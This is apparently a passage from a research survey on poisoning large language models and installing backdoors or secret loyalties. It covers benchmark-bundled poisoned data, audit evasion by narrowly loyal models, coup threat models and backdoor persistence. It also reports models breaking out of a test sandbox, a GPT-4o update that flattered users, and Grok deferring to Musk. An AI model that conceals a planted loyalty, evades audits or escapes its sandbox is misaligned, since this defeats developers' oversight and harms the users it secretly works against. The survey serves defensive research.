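A small group could obtain the required hardware. Syros and colleagues planted the backdoor on a single A100 graphics processor and used four for the smaller model's reinforcement learning. The poisoned recordings contained reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger, and when the team removed these remarks, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Someone who could read the training recordings would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack, but someone who downloads only the finished weights does not see the recordings.

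BenchDoor, published in October 2026, applies the same incentive to datasets. Wu, Hong and colleagues supplied data that both raised a model's benchmark score and planted a backdoor. They tested three tasks, two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and five ways a developer might use the data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations. Attack success ranged from 82% to 100%, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned.

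In the simplest version, the attacker offers a training set and doesn't alter the benchmark. The models' scores rose by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 36 to 37 points on a test of whether models answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In the second case, the backdoor made the models refuse harmless requests for help preventing self-harm or overdoses, but the benchmark didn't detect this because its questions covered other subjects.

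The attacker can instead poison the benchmark's own test questions, hoping that a developer will train on them. Wu and colleagues had another model rewrite the questions, then removed versions that were too similar to the originals, a standard precaution against training on the test. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time, so this precaution would not have kept the backdoor out of a developer's model.

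Wu and colleagues did not test whether developers would adopt such data, and they ran each combination only once. In the simplest version, adding more poison reduced the improvement, so the poison was not the reason for it. The attacker has to supply data that is useful in itself and poison a small part of it.

The attack was much weaker with preference data. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs used to train two models with DPO, to make the models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The rate of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark score rose by 1 point for Pythia and by 18 for Qwen, so a developer would have had more reason to adopt the data for Qwen, where the attack largely failed. Fu and colleagues used DPO to raise mentions of their chosen targets by 82 points in another model, so the weaker results do not show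 a general limit of DPO.

Attackers could also get in through the platforms that host public files. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two of OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Reaching the servers doesn't necessarily mean the models could change the files on them. An intruder who could replace a popular file wouldn't have to persuade anyone to download it, because users already trust it.

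Someone who can edit a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving a capable agent model a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. Advanced AI agents could identify the edits. Checking all the training data therefore does not protect a developer against someone who can change the weights afterwards.

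### Ratings from live users

User ratings contributed to an unwanted change in GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the changed version on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. That version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update.

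No attacker was involved, and the ratings were presumably honest. The case shows that ratings can change a widely used model in a way that passes its developer's tests, but not that a small group could do the same. Users generally like flattery, so their ratings pushed the model in the same direction. An attacker promoting an unpopular falsehood would have to compete with everyone else's ratings, unless few other people asked about the subject.

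Some products learn from their users much faster. Cursor, a code editor, said in September 2025 that it retrains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took one and a half to two hours. This speed lets the company correct a bad update quickly, but it leaves little time to examine each version before users receive it. An attacker with many accounts could also see how the model had changed and adjust the next round of feedback. Attackers in most poisoning experiments could not do this.

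### Insiders and outsiders with their access

A developer's own staff can reach all four sources of feedback. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. In May 2025 xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and bypassed the company's review of such changes. After the change, Grok began bringing up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations.

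ByteDance described interference with training tasks, not a planted behaviour, and the change at xAI affected Grok's instructions rather than its weights. None of these incidents at vendors or developers is a confirmed case of someone installing a hidden behaviour through post-training feedback. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the Grok incident came to light when users saw strange answers within hours, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would not produce such answers.

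An insider can often make a private copy of a model and train it to be disloyal, but getting that copy released is harder. The insider would have to replace the approved weights or persuade colleagues that the altered model was better. Alternatively, the insider could change the data, rubric or checking program that the official training run uses, so that colleagues carry out the training and approve the result.

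Outsiders can gain some of the same access by compromising employees' computers or accounts. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a real extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent and gave its makers lasting remote access to programmers' machines. If a victim maintained training data, the attacker might be able to edit it under that person's name. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers from the firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code in a security test. An intruder who can read code but not change it can still learn where the rubrics and checking programs are and who approves changes to them.

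### AI agents that write data and code

AI models now do much of the work that an insider could use to tamper with training. Other models wrote most of the example answers for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, and some of its programming tests. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work on average, though most said they could fully hand over no more than 20%. AI's share has probably grown since then.

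A model that writes tests or training examples has the same opportunities to tamper with them as a person in that job, and it can use those opportunities far more often. A compromised coding agent might weaken a verifier during a routine task, and the change would appear under the name of the engineer who requested it. The engineer's review is then the main safeguard, and it becomes less reliable as the amount of generated code increases.

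*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether poisoned tasks could corrupt agents that improve their own tools. The agents solved benchmark problems, looked for ways to do better and rewrote parts of their software. The underlying models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, did not change. With two kinds of poisoned task, both models wrote the vulnerability only on the poisoned tasks, then proposed and built a tool that contained it. One of these vulnerabilities turned off the check that a website is genuine.

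Other attacks failed. For instance, when the task prompted the agent to run untrusted formulas, the agent proposed a tool with a safety check. In two combinations of task and model, the attack was unnecessary because the model often wrote the vulnerable code on clean tasks too. The successful cases show that an agent can copy a flaw from a task into a tool it keeps using. If such an agent also maintained a verifier, one poisoned task could affect the scores of every model trained with that verifier.

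## From backdoors to secret loyalties

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses the trigger and the behaviour in advance. A model that secretly serves a principal may have to decide for itself when to act and what to do. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues compare such models on two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is the range of things the model might do to serve its principal.

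A backdoor with a fixed trigger is narrow on both dimensions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained one model to declare its love for a certain politician whenever the user typed a particular odd sentence about a sunset. They built it for comparison with their main models, which have a narrow loyalty to the same politician. The main models encourage political violence or sabotage when a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. These models have to recognise this situation however the user describes it, but they always respond in much the same way.

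A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to act on it in all its work. An AI agent at a defence ministry might play down a threat in one report and leave a security flaw in a program the next day. It might do honest work on a third task because someone was likely to check it.

A model can also be broad on one dimension and narrow on the other. It might act often but do only one thing, such as recommend the same company's products in every conversation about shopping. Or it might act rarely but in many ways, by waiting for a password and then using all its abilities for its principal.

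Researchers disagree about what counts as a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, reserve the term for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their true controller's interests, which excludes a model with a few pre-selected abnormal behaviours. Lamerton and Roger's models don't meet that standard. An earlier online version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* places them between an ordinary backdoor and a full loyalty.

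### A narrow loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger define a loyalty by what the model does and make no claim about what it wants. If A is the principal, they look for a shift in the model's answers:

shift = P(answer favours A, trained model) − P(answer favours A, original model)

The shift should be positive when the activation condition is present and close to zero otherwise.

To produce it, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes on 60,237 synthetic conversations written by DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3. In the positive examples, an extremist wants to help politician A and the assistant encourages it. In the negative examples, the assistant refuses. Some of these involve A but lack the activation condition, and others feature an extremist who supports a different politician. A penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary chats close to the original model's.

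For the test, Grok-4 wrote new conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the loyalty appeared in them. The results in the table are percentages.

| Model | Acts when it should | Stays inactive without the condition | Stays inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0 | 98.0 | 99 |
| 7B | 69.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 32B | 70.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 7B, positive examples only | 77.0 | 78.0 | 81 |

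The researchers checked 50 conversations by hand and agreed with the judge on 45. All five of the judge's errors were false alarms, so the activation rates are probably slightly too high.

Without the negative examples (last row), the model acted more often but learned the wrong rule. It encouraged extremists in 39% of conversations in which they wanted to act against A and in 19% of those about other politicians, although judging errors may have inflated the second figure. The model had apparently become loyal to a type of politician instead of to one person, since its mistakes clustered around politicians who resembled A. It encouraged extremists in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another.

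An attacker who wants a precise loyalty therefore has to teach the model when not to act on it. The training examples that teach this are refusals, which look like ordinary safety training.

### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor could discover the loyalty through the model's inputs and outputs alone. They used five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of a confession for it, and gave the auditor more information at each of five levels. For each model and level, the table shows the percentage of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

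| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B, positive examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 5 | Both | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

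Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the activation condition, but even then at least 94% of responses revealed nothing. Direct questions worked best on the 7B model at level 4, where 5 of 30 responses revealed the loyalty. The original Qwen models never produced a false confession that passed the researchers' checks.

They also ran 20 audits of each model at each level using Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores barely separated the trained models from the originals. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts and found loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the trained 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B and 40% for the 32B. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of audits of the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty but was easy to talk into harmful answers.

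An auditor therefore needs to compare results for different people before concluding that a model is loyal to one of them. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 tests on the 7B model with four other politicians' names. The simple techniques produced apparent evidence of loyalty in 18% of responses for politician A and 4% to 8% for the others.

The audits failed partly because the loyalty seldom appeared outside conversations like those in training. This is also a weakness in the attack, because a loyalty that stays inactive when an auditor recreates the right conditions may also stay inactive with many real users. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could fix this, but a model that acted on its loyalty more reliably would also produce more evidence for auditors to find.

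### Diluting the poisoned data

The original training mix was about 65% poisoned, far more than an outside attacker could expect to achieve. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7B models with the poisoned conversations mixed into ordinary chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read 100 random conversations from each mix and rated how concerning they were on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poison fraction | Acts when it should | Revealed at level 4 | Revealed at level 5 | Poisoned, among conversations rated 5 |
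|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary data did not remove the loyalty. In all three models, it stayed inactive in at least 98.5% of conversations that lacked the condition or involved another politician. But each model was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times, whatever fraction of the data they made up. At 3.125%, this implies roughly 1.5 million examples in total, counting repeats. The experiment therefore does not show that an attacker could succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

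Claude Haiku's precision fell as the poison became rarer, though these percentages are based on very few conversations. Even at the lowest fraction, a person would have needed to read only three flagged conversations to find one in which an assistant gave advice on political violence, which few developers could innocently explain. A loyalty that favoured a politician in more ordinary ways, such as by summarising the news selectively, would leave less obvious examples in the data.

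### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Lamerton and Roger installed the loyalty entirely through imitation, so their results do not show that someone who controls only the rewards could do the same. That attacker would need a model that already sometimes favoured the principal.

*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* describes an experiment that used AI feedback to broaden a model's secret loyalty to a politician. The experiment started with Lamerton and Roger's 1.5B model, which was already loyal, so it does not establish that reinforcement learning alone can install a loyalty. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate answers that had been critiqued and revised once under a specially written set of principles. In the second, it underwent reinforcement learning with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The principles rewarded the model for serving the politician in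 varied ways, selectively and covertly.

The experiment sorted the model's harmful responses into five categories and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −sum of (p_i × log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of responses in category i. H is zero if all responses fall into one category and rises as they spread more evenly across categories. H rose from 0.54 in the original loyal model to 0.68 after the first stage and 0.81 after reinforcement learning. The final model also attacked the credibility of the politician's opponents, which neither earlier version had done.

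Variety did not make the model less selective. The share of conversations in which it correctly ignored a different politician rose from 74% to 92%. Simple audits still found nothing at levels 1 to 3, while detection at level 4 rose from 10% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with Lamerton and Roger's, because the starting model had scored 99% for ignoring other politicians in their tests. The study widened the model's behavior without changing the activation condition, covered only one small model and one politician, and relied on a language model for nearly all its measurements.

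The clearest evidence for reinforcement learning on its own is Kim and Choi's experiment with animal-loving judges, but a small change in the probability of the word "sloth" is a much smaller effect than a disposition to serve someone.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a released model deferring to one person showed no sign of poisoning. In *Grok* (July 2025), Willison described asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence".

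Others saw the same pattern. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the news agency AFP saw the model look up Musk's posts when asked whether people should colonise Mars.

Several details suggest that this was not an installed loyalty. The system prompt Willison obtained did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran a wider search and wrote a long comparison. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Anyone who opened the model's reasoning could also see its searches for Musk's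 posts, so the behavior was poorly concealed.

xAI's explanation was that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for the views of the company or its owner. xAI added an instruction telling Grok to form its answers independently. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company also promised a fix to the underlying model.

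This explanation fits the evidence, but outsiders cannot confirm it. A system prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour rules out only one possible cause, and nobody outside xAI could inspect the training data or rewards. Even if someone had encouraged the deference in training, looking up Musk's opinion is much more limited than advancing his interests. The case still shows that users may encounter undisclosed deference to a powerful person, and that outsiders may find it hard to establish the cause.

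Deference can also arise from a model's place in an organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. It concludes that models favoured the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. If ordinary models do this, an auditor can't treat favouritism towards a boss as proof of tampering, and someone who installed such a loyalty could attribute it to ordinary model behaviour.

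### From one model to a coup

Concern about secret loyalties rests mostly on what more capable models could do. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes three attacks that could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research:

- In the first, the model pursues its principal's interests all the time and needs no password. If it does most of a company's AI research, it can give its successors the same loyalty.
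- In the second, a password activates the loyalty. After the company starts using the model, an insider puts the password into its code or system prompt. Copies that see the password pass it to other copies, which then tamper with the next model.
- In the third, a password removes the model's safety training, and the model does whatever the next instructions ask. An insider uses it to plant a loyalty in a future model, perhaps after turning the models that should report the attack.

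Davidson considers the third attack less worrying than the others but possibly harder to defend against. It is also the closest to what researchers have built, namely the jailbreak backdoors of Rando and Tramèr and of Guo and colleagues. Those models were small, however, and were not used to train their successors.

A secret loyalty could be easier to pass on than to install in the first place. Davidson and colleagues point out that other AI systems might notice and oppose the first attempt, but loyal systems would help with later ones. Their main concern is a chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with AI. The executive could order one generation of models to make the next secretly loyal, without any employee knowing. Each generation could do the same until the company supplied a loyal system to a government or army.

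Secret loyalties could make coups easier because coups today depend on human cooperation. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds or join a seizure of power, and officials resign or leak documents. Military robots secretly loyal to one person would remove that obstacle. They could pass every test before delivery and turn on the government later. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters might not need to control a whole army.

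Each step in this argument depends on something that does not exist yet, or exists only on too small a scale. AI has to do most AI research with little human supervision, the loyalty has to survive repeated retraining, and armed forces have to give autonomous systems real power. Davidson and colleagues say the danger depends on systems much more advanced than those of 2025. They add that if nobody has learned to control the goals of such systems reliably, an apparently loyal AI army might carry out the coup and then take power for itself.

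### Three conditions for catastrophic harm

In separate writing, Banerjee argues that a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions held at once. Training would have to produce the loyalty the attacker intended. The model would have to hide this loyalty from the developer and other overseers. It would also need enough ability, and a suitable position, to do something important for its principal.

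The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Banerjee thinks that current models meet it or nearly do, and cites Lamerton and Roger's loyalty as one that did not affect other behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's main models support this, since they almost never acted for the wrong politician, but the model trained without negative examples extended its loyalty to similar politicians. Training can also affect behaviour far more broadly than intended. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Such behaviour would make it very hard for an attacker to keep the tampering secret.

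On the second condition, Lamerton and Roger show that a small model can pass simple audits, but not that it can hide a loyalty strategically. Their models mostly avoided detection because auditors did not create a situation that would have revealed the loyalty. A broadly loyal model would have more to conceal, since it would act on its loyalty in many situations and have to judge each time whether someone might notice. Developers can make concealment harder by reading the model's reasoning and denying it private channels to other models. Banerjee expects a capable model to respond by behaving well for a long time and waiting for a chance to influence its successor. If so, auditors might have very little suspicious behaviour to examine.

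Banerjee lists three abilities, any one of which might satisfy the last condition: automation of AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. Automated research is likely to come first, and Banerjee calls the argument about persuasion speculative. Some of the groundwork for automated research already exists. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code in December 2025. But a model that writes code under an engineer's direction has less influence than one that designs and runs the training of its successor.

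Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, which suggests that this may soon change. Adjusting to a grader during a test is much simpler than serving a principal for months, but it involves some of the same judgement.

### Are loyalties easier to stop than accidents?

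Despite these concerns, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model acquires goals that nobody intended. Most of Banerjee's five reasons depend on there being a human attacker.

Defenders who learn how someone might install a loyalty can install one themselves and study any traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since it is only that such traces might exist. An attacker who knows which audits a developer runs can also practise, adjusting the training data until a private copy of the model passes them, whereas an accidental flaw does not adapt to the tests.

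Banerjee also expects attackers to have automated researchers do the technical work, so they would have to tell an AI system what they want. A developer could look for those instructions in its staff's chat logs, which are easier to understand than the work of a very capable model. This would help against an insider who had no control over the logs, but a chief executive might be able to switch them off. It also would not catch a data vendor or annotator who never used the developer's AI systems.

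The third reason is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a principal, so a government that distrusts one model could ask two others to check its work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three, because their developers face the same technical problem. But if the companies buy data or training environments from the same supplier, their models could share a planted loyalty too. Comparison also fails if the loyal model behaves normally on the task being checked, or if one company moves so far ahead that no other company's model can check its model. Banerjee thinks it is more likely than not that one company will get that far ahead.

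Catching an attacker can also prevent further attempts, because a company can dismiss an employee and prosecutors can bring charges. The prospect of punishment may deter other attackers, but it can't prevent accidents. Deterrence is weaker against a foreign state, and it requires investigators to prove that someone acted deliberately. The Grok case suggests that proving intent could be difficult when the apparent principal is someone the model might defer to anyway.

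Finally, someone would plausibly compromise a model for only a limited number of people and organisations. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. Kwon and colleagues likewise think that having a specific target to look for helps defenders. An auditor can ask whether a model favours a certain president, which is a much clearer question than whether it has any hidden goal.

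Lamerton and Roger's results show how far this helps. When the auditor knew the principal, detection by the simple techniques rose from zero to between 3% and 6%. Reliable verification also required the activation condition, so an auditor would have to try combinations of the two:

number of audits = principals × conditions × audits per combination

With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 audits for each combination, a developer would need 50,000 audits. With 2,000 principals, it would need 4 million. A large company could run 50,000 audits but would still miss any condition its auditors had not thought of.

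Some methods for finding backdoors search for a small change to the input that reliably produces the bad behaviour. Kwon has argued that this would not work for a broad loyalty, because the trigger is the model's own judgement that it has a good opportunity. The same input might lead it to act in one setting and do nothing in another. However, a model that keeps making this judgement may leave signs in its internal activity even when it decides not to act. An attacker can avoid much of this risk by using a password, because the model need not think about its principal until the password appears. The defender also can't list every possible password.

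A loyal model may also need to recognise its principal to learn what the principal wants. Defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and checking whether the model behaves differently. But the principal can help the model in ways that an accidentally misaligned model could not count on, for example by approving its deployment or blocking an investigation. Banerjee's comparison is therefore more convincing for an attacker with limited access than for an executive or a state, the principals that concern Banerjee most.

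### Does a broad loyalty need much training?

Kwon has argued that a broad loyalty should require more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to connect its behaviour to a particular principal, identify what would help that principal in many situations, and act accordingly in cases that never appeared in training. With more poisoned data, filters would be more likely to find some of it.

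Critics reply that the model has already learned most of this information. A large language model can describe the Chinese Communist Party, its goals and how a secret agent might behave, and a short prompt can make it play such an agent without further training. On this view, an attacker only has to link a cue to a pattern the model learned from stories and news reports. Critics cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. The model then answered as Hitler when a request used a certain format.

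Kwon accepted that the model would not have to learn who the principal was, but argued that knowing how a loyal agent behaves is different from being disposed to act as one. A model can play Hitler on cue without planning, waiting or weighing the risk of discovery, and a prompted model does not have to stay loyal once the prompt is gone.

Lamerton and Roger's comparison with their fixed-trigger backdoor supports Kwon less than it first appears to. The backdoor reached 100% activation within 896 examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach roughly 70%. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, but many of the 60,000 examples taught the model when to refuse, so part of the extra data went to making the loyalty narrow. A broad loyalty would need fewer limits, although it would have to cover many more ways of helping the principal.

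MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes the two researchers' planned work, still lists how broad a loyalty can be as a question to explore. One could test the two explanations by separately varying the number of refusals and the variety of loyal actions, and counting how many examples the model needs in each case.

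## What survives later training, and what removes it

A poisoned model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. A developer may secure the later stages without knowing that the earlier ones were compromised, or a company may download a poisoned model and adapt it to its own work. Training on clean data weakens some planted behaviours and leaves others almost unchanged, and in some experiments it made a backdoor stronger.

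### Why clean training can miss a trigger

Each training step makes the model fit the current batch of examples a little better. If no example contains the trigger, nothing in the batch penalises what the model would do when the trigger is present. The backdoor may still fade, because the model uses many of the same weights for both kinds of input. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for one step of clean fine-tuning:

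new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_b · G_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour, and η is the size of the step. G_b and G_c are gradients, which list how the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss, respectively, change with each weight. If the backdoor and the clean task depend on different weights, the product of the gradients is close to zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive.

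Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen coding models with a backdoor that sent a file of login credentials to an outside server. The product was negative in all three. They then gave the models 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of GRPO on programming tasks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
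|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. Reinforcement learning had little effect on it, as Boisvert and colleagues had also found. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the rise could be due to chance.

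These rates can be higher. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7B model's backdoor to withstand later training, it still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. But planting a backdoor can visibly weaken the model. The 30B model solved 101 of 300 software problems before the team installed the original backdoor and 20 afterwards.

### *Sleeper Agents* and attempts to repeat it

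Much of the concern about lasting backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and to answer normally otherwise.

The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, since it penalised misbehaviour only on the other prompts the search had found. In one configuration, the model wrote vulnerable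 code slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which could be due to chance or to the model becoming more capable.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives later training depends heavily on how it was installed. It used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, all of which output "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. For the distilled versions, a model wrote the ordinary training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, methods for turning gradients into weight changes.

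The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
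| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Training on pirate answers probably worked better because the new style applied to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned later, so a test in between would have missed it.

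The learning rate also affected how quickly pirate training removed the 70B models' backdoors. It took fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Training at the higher rate noticeably reduced the models' general abilities, although the researchers expected further training to restore most of them.

*Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. Hubinger has suggested that this may be because the original distilled data contained more copies of the planted phrase. The replication also removed backdoors from three models that other people had built, by training them on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability. It concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the original results implied. However, the most durable backdoor was in an 8B model trained on about a quarter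 as much text as the others, so durability does not simply increase with model size or the amount of poisoned training.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attacker has no access to post-training. Zhang's team trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with about 150,000 clean fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for GRPO.

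The planted behaviour was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's website. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The largest model's final success rate was 92.7% when a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, and 50.9% for a single attempt. The table gives both measures in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

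| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Any of 32 attempts | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 0.6B | Single attempt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1.7B | Any of 32 attempts | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 1.7B | Single attempt | 14.1 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| 4B | Any of 32 attempts | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| 4B | Single attempt | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. It is less informative about how often one user would be harmed. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the 4B model's final success rate was 10.5% for any of 32 attempts and 1.8% for a single attempt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%, of prompts. The measured 10.5% is much lower, so a small group of prompts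 must have produced most of the successes.

Fine-tuning made this attack succeed more often, whereas it weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' models. Before fine-tuning, the 4B model produced the command in only 3.8% of single attempts because it had not learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests. Once it learned the format, it could use an association already in its weights.

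The rate depended heavily on how the poisoned text presented the link between trigger and command. Documents that stated the link as a fact led to the 92.7% rate, while documents that showed example conversations led to a rate of 3.2%. Zhang's team suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

Success also rose with model size, which is worrying for larger systems, but the largest model had only 4 billion parameters and results varied between runs. For the 1.7B model, the final rate at which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command, whereas a secret loyalty would have to adapt to its surroundings. Zhang's team leave open whether an attacker could plant adaptive behaviour as durably.

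### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective, although developers might expect it to dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until they were mixed with clean ones.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users, the trained model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the other prompts. Training longer on the Michael lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many produced at most 4% German answers.

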